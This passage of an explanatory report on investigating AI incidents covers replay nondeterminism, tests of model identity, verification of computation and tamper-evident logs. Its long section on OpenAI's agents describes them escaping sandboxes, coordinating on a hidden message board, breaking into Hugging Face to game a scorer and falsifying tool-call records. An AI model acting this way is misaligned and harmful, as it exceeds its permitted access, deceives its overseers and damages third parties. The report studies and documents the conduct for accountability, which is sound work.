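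The material a model retrieves also changes. A week after the July posts, xAI explained that a newer model, Grok 4, had no surname and searched the internet when someone asked for one. It found the meme about the "MechaHitler" episode and gave that as its name, according to Willison (2025). A few weeks earlier, the same question would not have turned up the meme. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Replaying either question requires the search results from the original day.

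A service may also route each request to one of several models without telling the user. The provider may update a model without changing its name, or retire it, in which case only someone with the old weights can run it again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat silent updates as the main obstacle for investigators who have only a system's inputs and outputs, and hidden routing as another reason AI systems are hard to reproduce.

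The last cause is rounding, which remains even if the investigator has eliminated all the others. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. In the standard number format, 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to compute each token, and a tiny difference in the result can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, after which it continues from a different text.

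### A thousand runs at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, shows that these differences arise mainly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. Servers combine requests from different users to save time, and the software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the cause was the unpredictable order in which the parts of a graphics chip finish their work, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

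To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City".

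These counts imply that two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. So if an investigator re-runs a long answer on an ordinary server, even at temperature zero, and gets different words, the mismatch is not evidence that anyone altered the log. Short answers should be easier to reproduce, since these runs took more than a hundred tokens to diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the three operations that depend on batch size so that they always add numbers in the same order. With this "batch-invariant" code, all 1,000 answers were identical. The lab measured the slowdown in a separate test, in which a smaller model produced 1,000 short answers on one chip. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had not tried hard to optimise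 the code. Within two weeks, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, had built on this work to offer their own deterministic inference (LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)).

Deterministic replay would help investigators most by revealing incorrect records or altered answers. If a company has recorded the full context, model version, settings and seed, the replay should reproduce the answer exactly. If it doesn't, at least one of those records is wrong or someone has changed the answer. Investigators could also test causes more reliably, for example by removing one retrieved document and checking whether the harmful advice disappears. On an ordinary server, the advice might disappear even without removing the document.

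Even with deterministic settings, a model's output may change with a different chip or software version, so the company would have to keep the old hardware and software as well as the old weights. A successful replay also shows only that the recorded input leads to the recorded output. A company could fabricate a harmless conversation by writing a new prompt, running the model and saving the result, and the replay would still match.

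### Checking the model from its answers

Replay requires the investigator to know which model to run. An investigator who can't rely on the provider's statement alone can use statistical tests that compare the service's answers with those of a known model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the same 20 to 25 prompts to a service and to the original model, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. Their test measures whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do. It caught changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks in a median of 77% of trials, with a 5% false alarm rate. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta released.

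Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identified models from one-word answers by asking 165 of them to name a random number, colour, animal or city, in four languages. Models favoured certain answers, and these differed between models. For example, one version of Qwen chose 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. With the full set of 40 question types, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 one-word answers, the rate was just under 11%.

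One of Bruckner's results should make investigators cautious about product names. Palmyra X5, which its vendor sells as its own model, gave answers as similar to an open Qwen model's as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. But the fingerprints also change with how a company runs a model. Of 34 pairs of services offering the same model, 10 differed more than some pairs of unrelated models did. Bruckner presents these as statistical anomalies, not as accusations of fraud. The method excludes models that always reason before answering, including many of the newest.

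A provider might swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different temperatures and default prompts, which tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test adjusts for a general shift and then counts the answers that still look odd. Across 26 apparently honest services, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, it caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

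The other three settings should worry an investigator because all involved the previous release of the same model at the same size, as a silent update or rollback would. In one of them, the test never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. Earlier methods did worse. When *API-TAIL* allowed for the same range of honest settings, adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had no power against the main substitutes at the 10% rate.

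Another October paper, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), looks for evidence in the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show to users. This approach is useful because investigators of closed models rarely have better evidence.

These tests can identify a service's usual behaviour but not the model behind a single answer. Most also examine the service as it is now, so a fingerprint taken in June is of little use in investigating a harmful answer from February unless there is one from February to compare it with. *API-TAIL* is a partial exception because it needs only prompts and answers. An investigator with the model's weights could in principle apply it to a firm's archived conversations from the week of the incident, although its developers tested it on prompts they had chosen.

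### Checking the computation

With the weights and some help from the provider, an investigator can check the model's calculation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Token-DiFR that doesn't require exact determinism. The verifier feeds the recorded conversation into a trusted copy of the model, using the original seed, and calculates which token the software should have picked at each step and how far the recorded one fell short. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly and the rest are near misses. A wrong seed, compressed weights or a different model produces larger gaps.

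Token-DiFR detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly from 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs, so it could work on a single long answer. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and for one model the test did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the honest comparison runs used several kinds of chip. Karvonen and colleagues also describe checking services that don't share seeds by sending requests at temperature zero. A dishonest provider could evade this check by running the proper model only for those requests.

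In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact record of the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens as the model generates text. Each record takes 258 bytes. The verifier later runs the same text through the model and compares the numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. In the paper's experiments, the method distinguished four models without error.

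The test also detected altered system prompts, the kind of change at issue in the Grok cases. Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement, to avoid the subject of poverty or to praise tacos. Unaltered runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 large mismatches among the 128 numbers, and the test allowed 38. The altered prompts produced at least 67. If xAI had stored such records in July 2025, someone with Grok's weights and the rest of the context could have tested whether the published prompt was the one in use. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the test might still miss a very small edit.

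*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of computers its organisers did not control, used *TOPLOC* to check that the people running those computers had done the work honestly. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it.

However, Karvonen and colleagues point out a serious weakness in using internal records of this kind as evidence. The records show that a model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any answer, run it through the genuine model and save a valid record. Token-DiFR is less vulnerable to this because it also checks how the software picked each word.

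*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (April 2026) describes a method in which the provider sends, with each answer, a 224-byte commitment to a trace of the model's internal features. The verifier later asks to see randomly chosen parts of the trace. A provider that uses a cheaper model must either reveal the wrong trace or run the real model as well, which removes the saving. The commitment adds at most 2.1% to the work for a batch of 32 requests. This deters a provider that wants to save money, but one that wants to hide the cause of an injury might be willing to pay for the extra run.

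Mathematical proofs of the whole computation would be much stronger, but they still take far too long to produce. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

The remaining option is hardware attestation, in which a protected chip signs a hash of the software and weights loaded on it. The verifier compares that hash with the expected one and doesn't need the weights, which makes attestation attractive for closed models. Bruckner notes that an earlier study of model substitution recommended it because simple comparisons of outputs fail under ordinary variation.

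| Method | Reported errors | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 77% median detection, 5% false alarms | About 250 answers each from the service and a trusted copy |
| Bruckner | 7.3% equal error rate | Hundreds of one-word answers from each |
| *API-TAIL* | At most 6.9% false alarms; detection of a 10% swap ranges from 0 to 100% | 200 answers and the weights |
| Token-DiFR | Almost perfect for 4-bit compression after 300 tokens, with false alarms held to 1% | The weights, full context, settings and seed |
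| TOPLOC | None in the published tests | The weights, full context and records saved at the time |
| Hardware attestation | No sampling error, but the chip or its key may be compromised | Suitable chips in use at the time, and a trusted hash |

The right model can still run incorrectly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A hash of the weights would still have matched. Hardware attestation of the software would have matched too, because the faulty program was the one Anthropic meant to run.

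### What a version record should contain

Investigators would have much less of this work to do if providers supplied a model version attestation with each answer, which is timestamped proof of the version that produced it. The regulator in the advisory firm example lacked this proof. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list model version attestation as an open research problem. It has no agreed format, but the failures above suggest what one would have to include.

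| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Request number, and time in universal time | Nobody can place the answer before or after a prompt change |
| Hash of the weights, including any fine-tuned additions | The same version name may refer to a newer model |
| Numerical precision, software version and chip type | Compression or a bug can change answers from the right model |
| Hash of the full context window | An altered instruction or retrieved document goes unnoticed |
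| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Replay can estimate how often an answer occurs, but can't reproduce it |
| Routing decisions, and any other models or filters involved | Another model may have written or changed part of the answer |
| Hash of the answer before and after filtering | Someone could attach the record to different words |
| Signature and independent timestamp | The company could create the record after the complaint |

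The hashes would let a company prove what it used without revealing its weights or its customers' conversations. Short prompts need extra protection, because anyone can hash a list of likely questions and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each prompt before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps the number secret. The company must be able to produce the number later, and someone must also keep the text itself.

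A signed record can still be false if the software recorded the wrong version, so an investigator should test a sample of records by replaying them. If the replays match the records, the rest become more believable.

### Three harmful answers in 1,000

The woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin has a screenshot in which the chatbot answers "yes", but suppose the company has deleted its log. It still has the model version from that evening, so its engineers run her prompt 1,000 times with the same instructions and settings and a new seed each time. The chatbot advises against combining the drugs in 997 runs and answers "yes" in 3.

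This shows that the model can give the harmful answer, so the company can't claim that it is impossible. The best estimate of the rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%. At that rate, around 300 of every 100,000 people who asked the same question would get dangerous advice, which matters when deciding whether the product is safe.

Neither this nor the company's 99.7% success rate shows whether this woman got the harmful answer. People who get the correct answer have no reason to sue, so someone who complains is much more likely than the average user to be one of the 300. To judge the screenshot, a court would also have to consider how likely she was to fake it, which no number of replays can help determine.

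Finding the cause is a separate problem. Suppose an employee had tampered with the system prompt, as happened at xAI, and the altered version was live for 1% of the month. Engineers find that the chatbot says yes 30% of the time with the altered prompt, a hundred times as often as with the normal one. If her question could have arrived at any time that month, the normal prompt is still about as likely as the altered one to have led to her injury. The chance that she met the altered prompt and got a yes is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%, and the chance that she met the normal prompt and got a yes is 0.99 × 0.003, also about 0.3%. A reliable timestamp would help more than another thousand runs in determining which prompt she met.

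Zero harmful answers wouldn't have cleared the company either. After 1,000 runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the old model was gone and the engineers had used the current one instead, the result would describe only the current model. Had the company kept the seed and the full context, one run on deterministic software could have tested the screenshot directly. Reproducing the answer in the screenshot would have strongly supported her account. If the run had produced a different answer, either the screenshot or one of the company's records would have been wrong.

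## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

Replay can reveal an error in a record but can't identify who caused it. In the summer of 2026, investigators found that AI agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, the stored records of each agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and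 Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how to cheat on the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own.

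### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had two sources of evidence. One was its own platform logs, which recorded what reached its servers. The other was some of the agents' logs, which it recovered while shutting the agents out, from a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. A customer of Modal, a cloud provider, was running an evaluation program there. Anyone on the internet could reach the program, and the agents had taken it over as a base for the attack.

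Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The recovered logs have a weak chain of custody. The agents had administrator control of the machine that stored the logs, so they could have edited or deleted entries, and Hugging Face recovered only part of them. To compensate, it matched the recovered actions against its own platform logs, but this works only for actions that involved Hugging Face's systems.

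The agents had also encrypted many of their commands and split them into pieces. Hugging Face deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, an AI model that anyone can download and run. This use of AI is fairly safe, since a wrong decryption normally produces gibberish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI agents also read the whole action log to build the timeline and to separate real damage from decoys. An expert would have to check those judgements against the underlying log entries.

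Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack code. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. Another advantage, which Hugging Face couldn't have known about at the time, was avoiding a commercial model that might have come from the company whose agents had attacked it.

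Hugging Face's evidence showed what the agents did but not why. The company inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most were more interested in how the automated scorer worked. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or past attempts for about 30, although the investigators had no time to check this carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

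### How the two companies' records matched

On 20 July, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens among files the agents had stored in an outside account. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of these credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Because the two companies had kept their records separately, these matches make it very unlikely that they were investigating different incidents.

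Hugging Face's first recovered action comes six hours before the agents could run code on the Modal customer's machine, which OpenAI dates to 08:30 UTC on 9 July. The two timelines may still be consistent, because Hugging Face also counted submissions to the evaluation program, and the agents could have sent those before they took control of the program.

### Three visits to OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. They spent six days there, over three visits, because the first sets of data were incomplete.

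| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Share of activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of known steps in the attack | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same searches | About 30% of attack-related messages |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, with some overlap, for a total of about 1,300 | A search for any ExploitGym transcript from 7–13 July that mentioned the message board | A bit over 90% of message board activity |

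OpenAI's first method was to search transcripts for terms such as Hugging Face's domain name and the vulnerabilities that the agents had used. This finds transcripts resembling what the company already knows about, so it could easily miss others. An agent that spent its time organising other agents, or working on another way to cheat, might never have used any of those terms. The method for the third visit was simpler, and outsiders could judge it more easily.

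The investigators discovered the gap when they tried to trace messages to their authors. During the second visit they took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, which led to the estimate of roughly 30%.

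OpenAI deserves some credit for producing a broader set after the test came out badly. It had earlier said that assembling one would take substantial additional time, and the investigators had offered to publish with a warning about the gaps. The investigators learned only during the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool-call records. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its report would have left this out.

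### Where the 90% estimate comes from

For the final set, Wijk and colleagues again drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files. For each message, an AI model searched all the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote it. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, and for one it found neither. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, probably because one message appears in two categories.)

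The search identified an author for 99 of the 100 messages, so very few agents that posted on the board are missing from the data. The investigators estimated that agents in their set accounted for "well over 95%" of activity. But only 93 messages had a matching action, so they estimated that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. With a sample of only 100, both estimates are fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval starts just under 95% for the first and runs from about 86% to 97% for the second.

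Some of the missing activity was lost in resets, which returned an agent's virtual computer and memory to an earlier state. The recent part of the agent's transcript was lost too. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that later saw its own posts on the board and didn't remember sending them. Three other messages were sent between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the sender's transcript ended, so OpenAI's copies of those transcripts had probably been cut short.

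The investigators also estimated the loss from resets using how long the resets seemed to last, which gave 7.5% of the agents' running time. They thought this figure was too high and lowered it to 3–4%, which fits the message test. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers have to trust the investigators' adjustment.

The message test can find missing transcripts but not missing messages, because it starts with messages in OpenAI's copy of the board. The agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory, on outside services and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated that the copy contained at least 95% of the messages that passed through Artifactory. The investigators thought the estimate plausible but did not examine it closely.

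### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the individual times for the whole set with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for places where an agent had seen the actual time, for example in a response from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly. Many of the known times were available only because the agents had reached websites they should not have been able to reach.

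To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. They ran about 139,000 of these tests. The typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had close neighbours and was easy to estimate.

OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten where the time was estimated. This check is useful because the exact times came from a different record, but 20 actions are too few to reveal rare large errors. The reconstruction is accurate enough to follow an attack that lasted for days, but it could not reliably show which of two agents acted first within the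 same minute.

The reconstructed times generally agree with OpenAI's timeline. The investigators put the first leak of files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. But the two accounts differ on when the message board began. OpenAI lists the first post at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say that the agent that founded the board posted its first message at about 23:00, seven hours after discovering that it could create folders in Artifactory. OpenAI's entry is therefore probably one of the agent's test folders, which was only later interpreted as a message.

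The accounts also differ on how many credentials an agent found, and this difference is harder to explain. Both say it found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, and both quote the same excited line from its reasoning, but OpenAI counts 14 and Wijk and colleagues count two. The number matters to Hugging Face's users because each credential belonged to somebody's account.

### A message board that the agents could edit

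OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files. After piecing them together, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

By then, agents could have changed what was on the board. On 13 July they had forged administrator credentials for Artifactory, and by 19 July they also had administrator control of the computers it ran on. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, because the agents had little reason to. But the researchers' transcripts stop on 13 July, so they couldn't check what agents did in the week when deletion would have been easiest. Only a copy or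 a hash stored beyond the agents' reach before that week could show whether messages had been changed.

Agents had also used an earlier message board, leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, and by 4 July their activity had crashed it. OpenAI says it preserved the compromised system's storage on 5 July, and it started a new, empty system the next day. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch and accepted OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. If the preserved storage still contains the old messages, someone could check that assurance against them.

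OpenAI's response on 20 July may also have destroyed evidence. Its staff shut down programs the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and reimaged the compromised machines, replacing everything on them with a clean installation. They had good reason to hurry, because the agents controlled a research cluster. But unless someone copied the machines first, reimaging erased any traces the agents had left on them.

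### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain tool-call records that agents falsified to show a command or result different from the real one. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the exercises in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by falsifying the records.

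These records were inaccurate when captured. Nothing suggests that anyone edited the files later, so checking their hashes would not expose the false entries. The Horizon accounts had the same problem, but their false entries came mostly from bugs. Here the suspect could write to the record and choose which of its actions to misreport.

All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out more sophisticated ones, which would be harder to find. Their automated search had missed at least one known case, by the agent that founded the message board. They argue that if agents had gone much further, the data would include some cases of medium sophistication, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that agents improved gradually and that the search would have caught the intermediate cases.

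At least 20% of the agents clearly considered tampering in their reasoning, well above the 7%, and under looser definitions about 50% did. Many aimed to erase existing entries, but the investigators found no agent that had managed this by 13 July.

The investigators could detect the false entries partly because the agents had not altered their written reasoning. Some agents had written that a test worked, which contradicted the tool-call record beside it. This kind of check may fail in future investigations, because an agent that expects people to read its reasoning could leave out the incriminating parts.

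If a transcript misreports a command sent to Hugging Face, the company's server logs may show the real one. A command that ran only inside the agent's sandbox may have left no other record. An investigator should therefore treat a tool-call entry as the agent's account of what it did until another system's log confirms it.

### Asking a suspect's model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Like Hugging Face, the investigators ran into safety filters, but OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI also provided about $400,000 in computing credits.

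The model made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators spot-checked what they could but acknowledge that they often had to rely on the model's account.

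GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. In its write-up, the model didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second instance, asked to review the episode, said the first might have made the episode sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the action.

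The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. If OpenAI had allowed it, they could have reduced the risk of undetected lies by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and comparing the results. Agreement wouldn't prove that both models were right, but they would be less likely to share a motive to protect OpenAI's agents.

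The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. These steps protected the public and preserved the model's weights, but they also ruled out replay. Nobody outside the company could test whether the model would attack again in the same situation, or whether it would have stopped if told to.

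### Who set the terms

OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself well before the investigators arrived. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company promised a technical report after finishing its own review. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

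On 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access the proposal calls for, and the table compares this with the access the investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
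|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Most relevant transcripts for 7–13 July, through OpenAI's searches |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

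The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how the agents later took over parts of OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI's response to earlier warnings was also outside the investigation's scope, and this may be the most important exclusion. According to OpenAI, its staff investigated a security alert on 27 June and traced it to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of the message board. No independent investigator has reported on why that information didn't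 reach them.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the arrangement and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. This is a sensible safeguard because readers at least learn whether to worry about the redactions.

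Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement, saying that they took no payment apart from the computing credits and that OpenAI was generous with data and staff time. They think the inquiry sets an excellent precedent. They admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. It is to their credit that they disclosed this, but readers can't tell which passages were affected.

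A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was glad that OpenAI had allowed the inquiry but called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. The commenter asked why nobody was investigating the other times that agents had broken into OpenAI's systems. The criticism of the scope is fair, though it is aimed more at OpenAI than at the investigators. Three people with a week of access could hardly have covered the other break-ins properly, and if they had refused OpenAI's terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's version.

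### The comparison with air crashes

An airline whose aircraft has crashed in the United States has much less control over the evidence. Under a federal regulation, 49 CFR 830.10, the operator must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records as far as possible until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases them. Until the NTSB takes custody, people may move the wreckage only to free people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Anyone who moves it must, if possible, record its original position in sketches, notes and photographs. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the accident until the NTSB says otherwise.

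A similar rule for AI would have let OpenAI disconnect the compromised machines on 20 July, since they endangered others. But OpenAI would have had to copy the machines before wiping them, where it could do so safely, and keep its staff's messages about the 27 June alert.

The NTSB still needs help from the companies it investigates, because they know their aircraft best. Under its party system, the manufacturer, the airline and others with relevant expertise send technical staff, who work under the NTSB's investigator in charge. They cannot send lawyers or insurers. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB decides what to examine and writes the conclusion about the cause. Conflicts of interest remain, since a manufacturer's engineers may still influence an investigator who knows less than they do.

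OpenAI, by contrast, decided the scope of the investigation, ran the searches that selected the evidence and had the power to redact the report. The independent experts took part at its invitation. This voluntary arrangement was faster than a typical NTSB investigation, which often takes more than a year to produce a final report. The investigators started eight days after OpenAI admitted its involvement and published four weeks later, on 26 August. An AI regulator with powers like the NTSB's could secure the evidence in the first few days and still invite outside researchers to publish early findings.

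Companies can also cooperate more easily with the NTSB because federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still be presented in court. METR's report has no such protection, and OpenAI would have known that its opponents might quote it in court.

### The attorneys general and California's lawsuit

On 3 August, between the investigators' first and second visits, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent OpenAI a preservation letter. They listed 11 categories of material to keep and warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions for spoliation if they sued. They also told OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test and to protect any employees who reported wrongdoing.

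The categories reach well beyond the METR inquiry to include earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, staff complaints about safety, and the company's internal investigation. One category covers "all materials relating in any way" to the research model, which on its face would include the model's weights and training data. Wording this broad can cause disputes over cost, but it makes sense in a first letter from people who don't yet know what exists.

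The preservation letter doesn't have the force of a court order. It mainly makes it very hard for OpenAI to claim later that it didn't expect a lawsuit. OpenAI probably already had a duty to preserve evidence, since by 20 July it had good reason to think its agents had broken into another company. But the letter came two weeks after OpenAI started wiping compromised machines, and it couldn't recover any evidence lost before it arrived.

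California, which had not signed the letter, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To prove this, California will need to show what OpenAI knew before July, which METR's agreement excluded from the inquiry. The state can use discovery to request the storage that OpenAI preserved on 5 July, the staff's messages about the June alert and the transcripts from after 13 July. If OpenAI refuses, a judge will decide whether it must hand them over.

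## Tamper-evident logs: how they work and what they cannot prove

Tamper-evident logs can let other people detect changes to a record, but they don't prevent them. The logs continually produce hashes of their contents. A hash stored where OpenAI's agents couldn't alter it could have shown whether they had edited older messages on their board.

### A chain of four entries

Take the chatbot that told a woman on warfarin that she could take ibuprofen. Suppose its log of the exchange has four entries: the system prompt, her question, a tool call that looks up the two drugs in a database, and the answer. In a hash chain, the software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

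hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the text of entry n, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. The last hash, h₄, depends on all four entries and is called the head of the chain.

After the woman complains, an employee adds "My doctor has approved it" to entry 2. The table shows what an examiner finds after recomputing the chain. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

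| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt | a41c | a41c |
| 2. User prompt | 7be0 | 19d3 |
| 3. Tool call | c952 | 60fa |
| 4. Output | 0f8d | b27e |

The check fails at entry 2. If the employee replaces the stored hash there with 19d3, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because the software originally computed c952 from 7be0. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace the last three hashes, and that changes the head.

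The examiner's software must turn each entry into exactly the same bytes as the original software did. If it writes the fields in a different order or adds a space, an unaltered log will look altered. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that avoids this problem by allowing only one way of writing each record.

### Who holds the head

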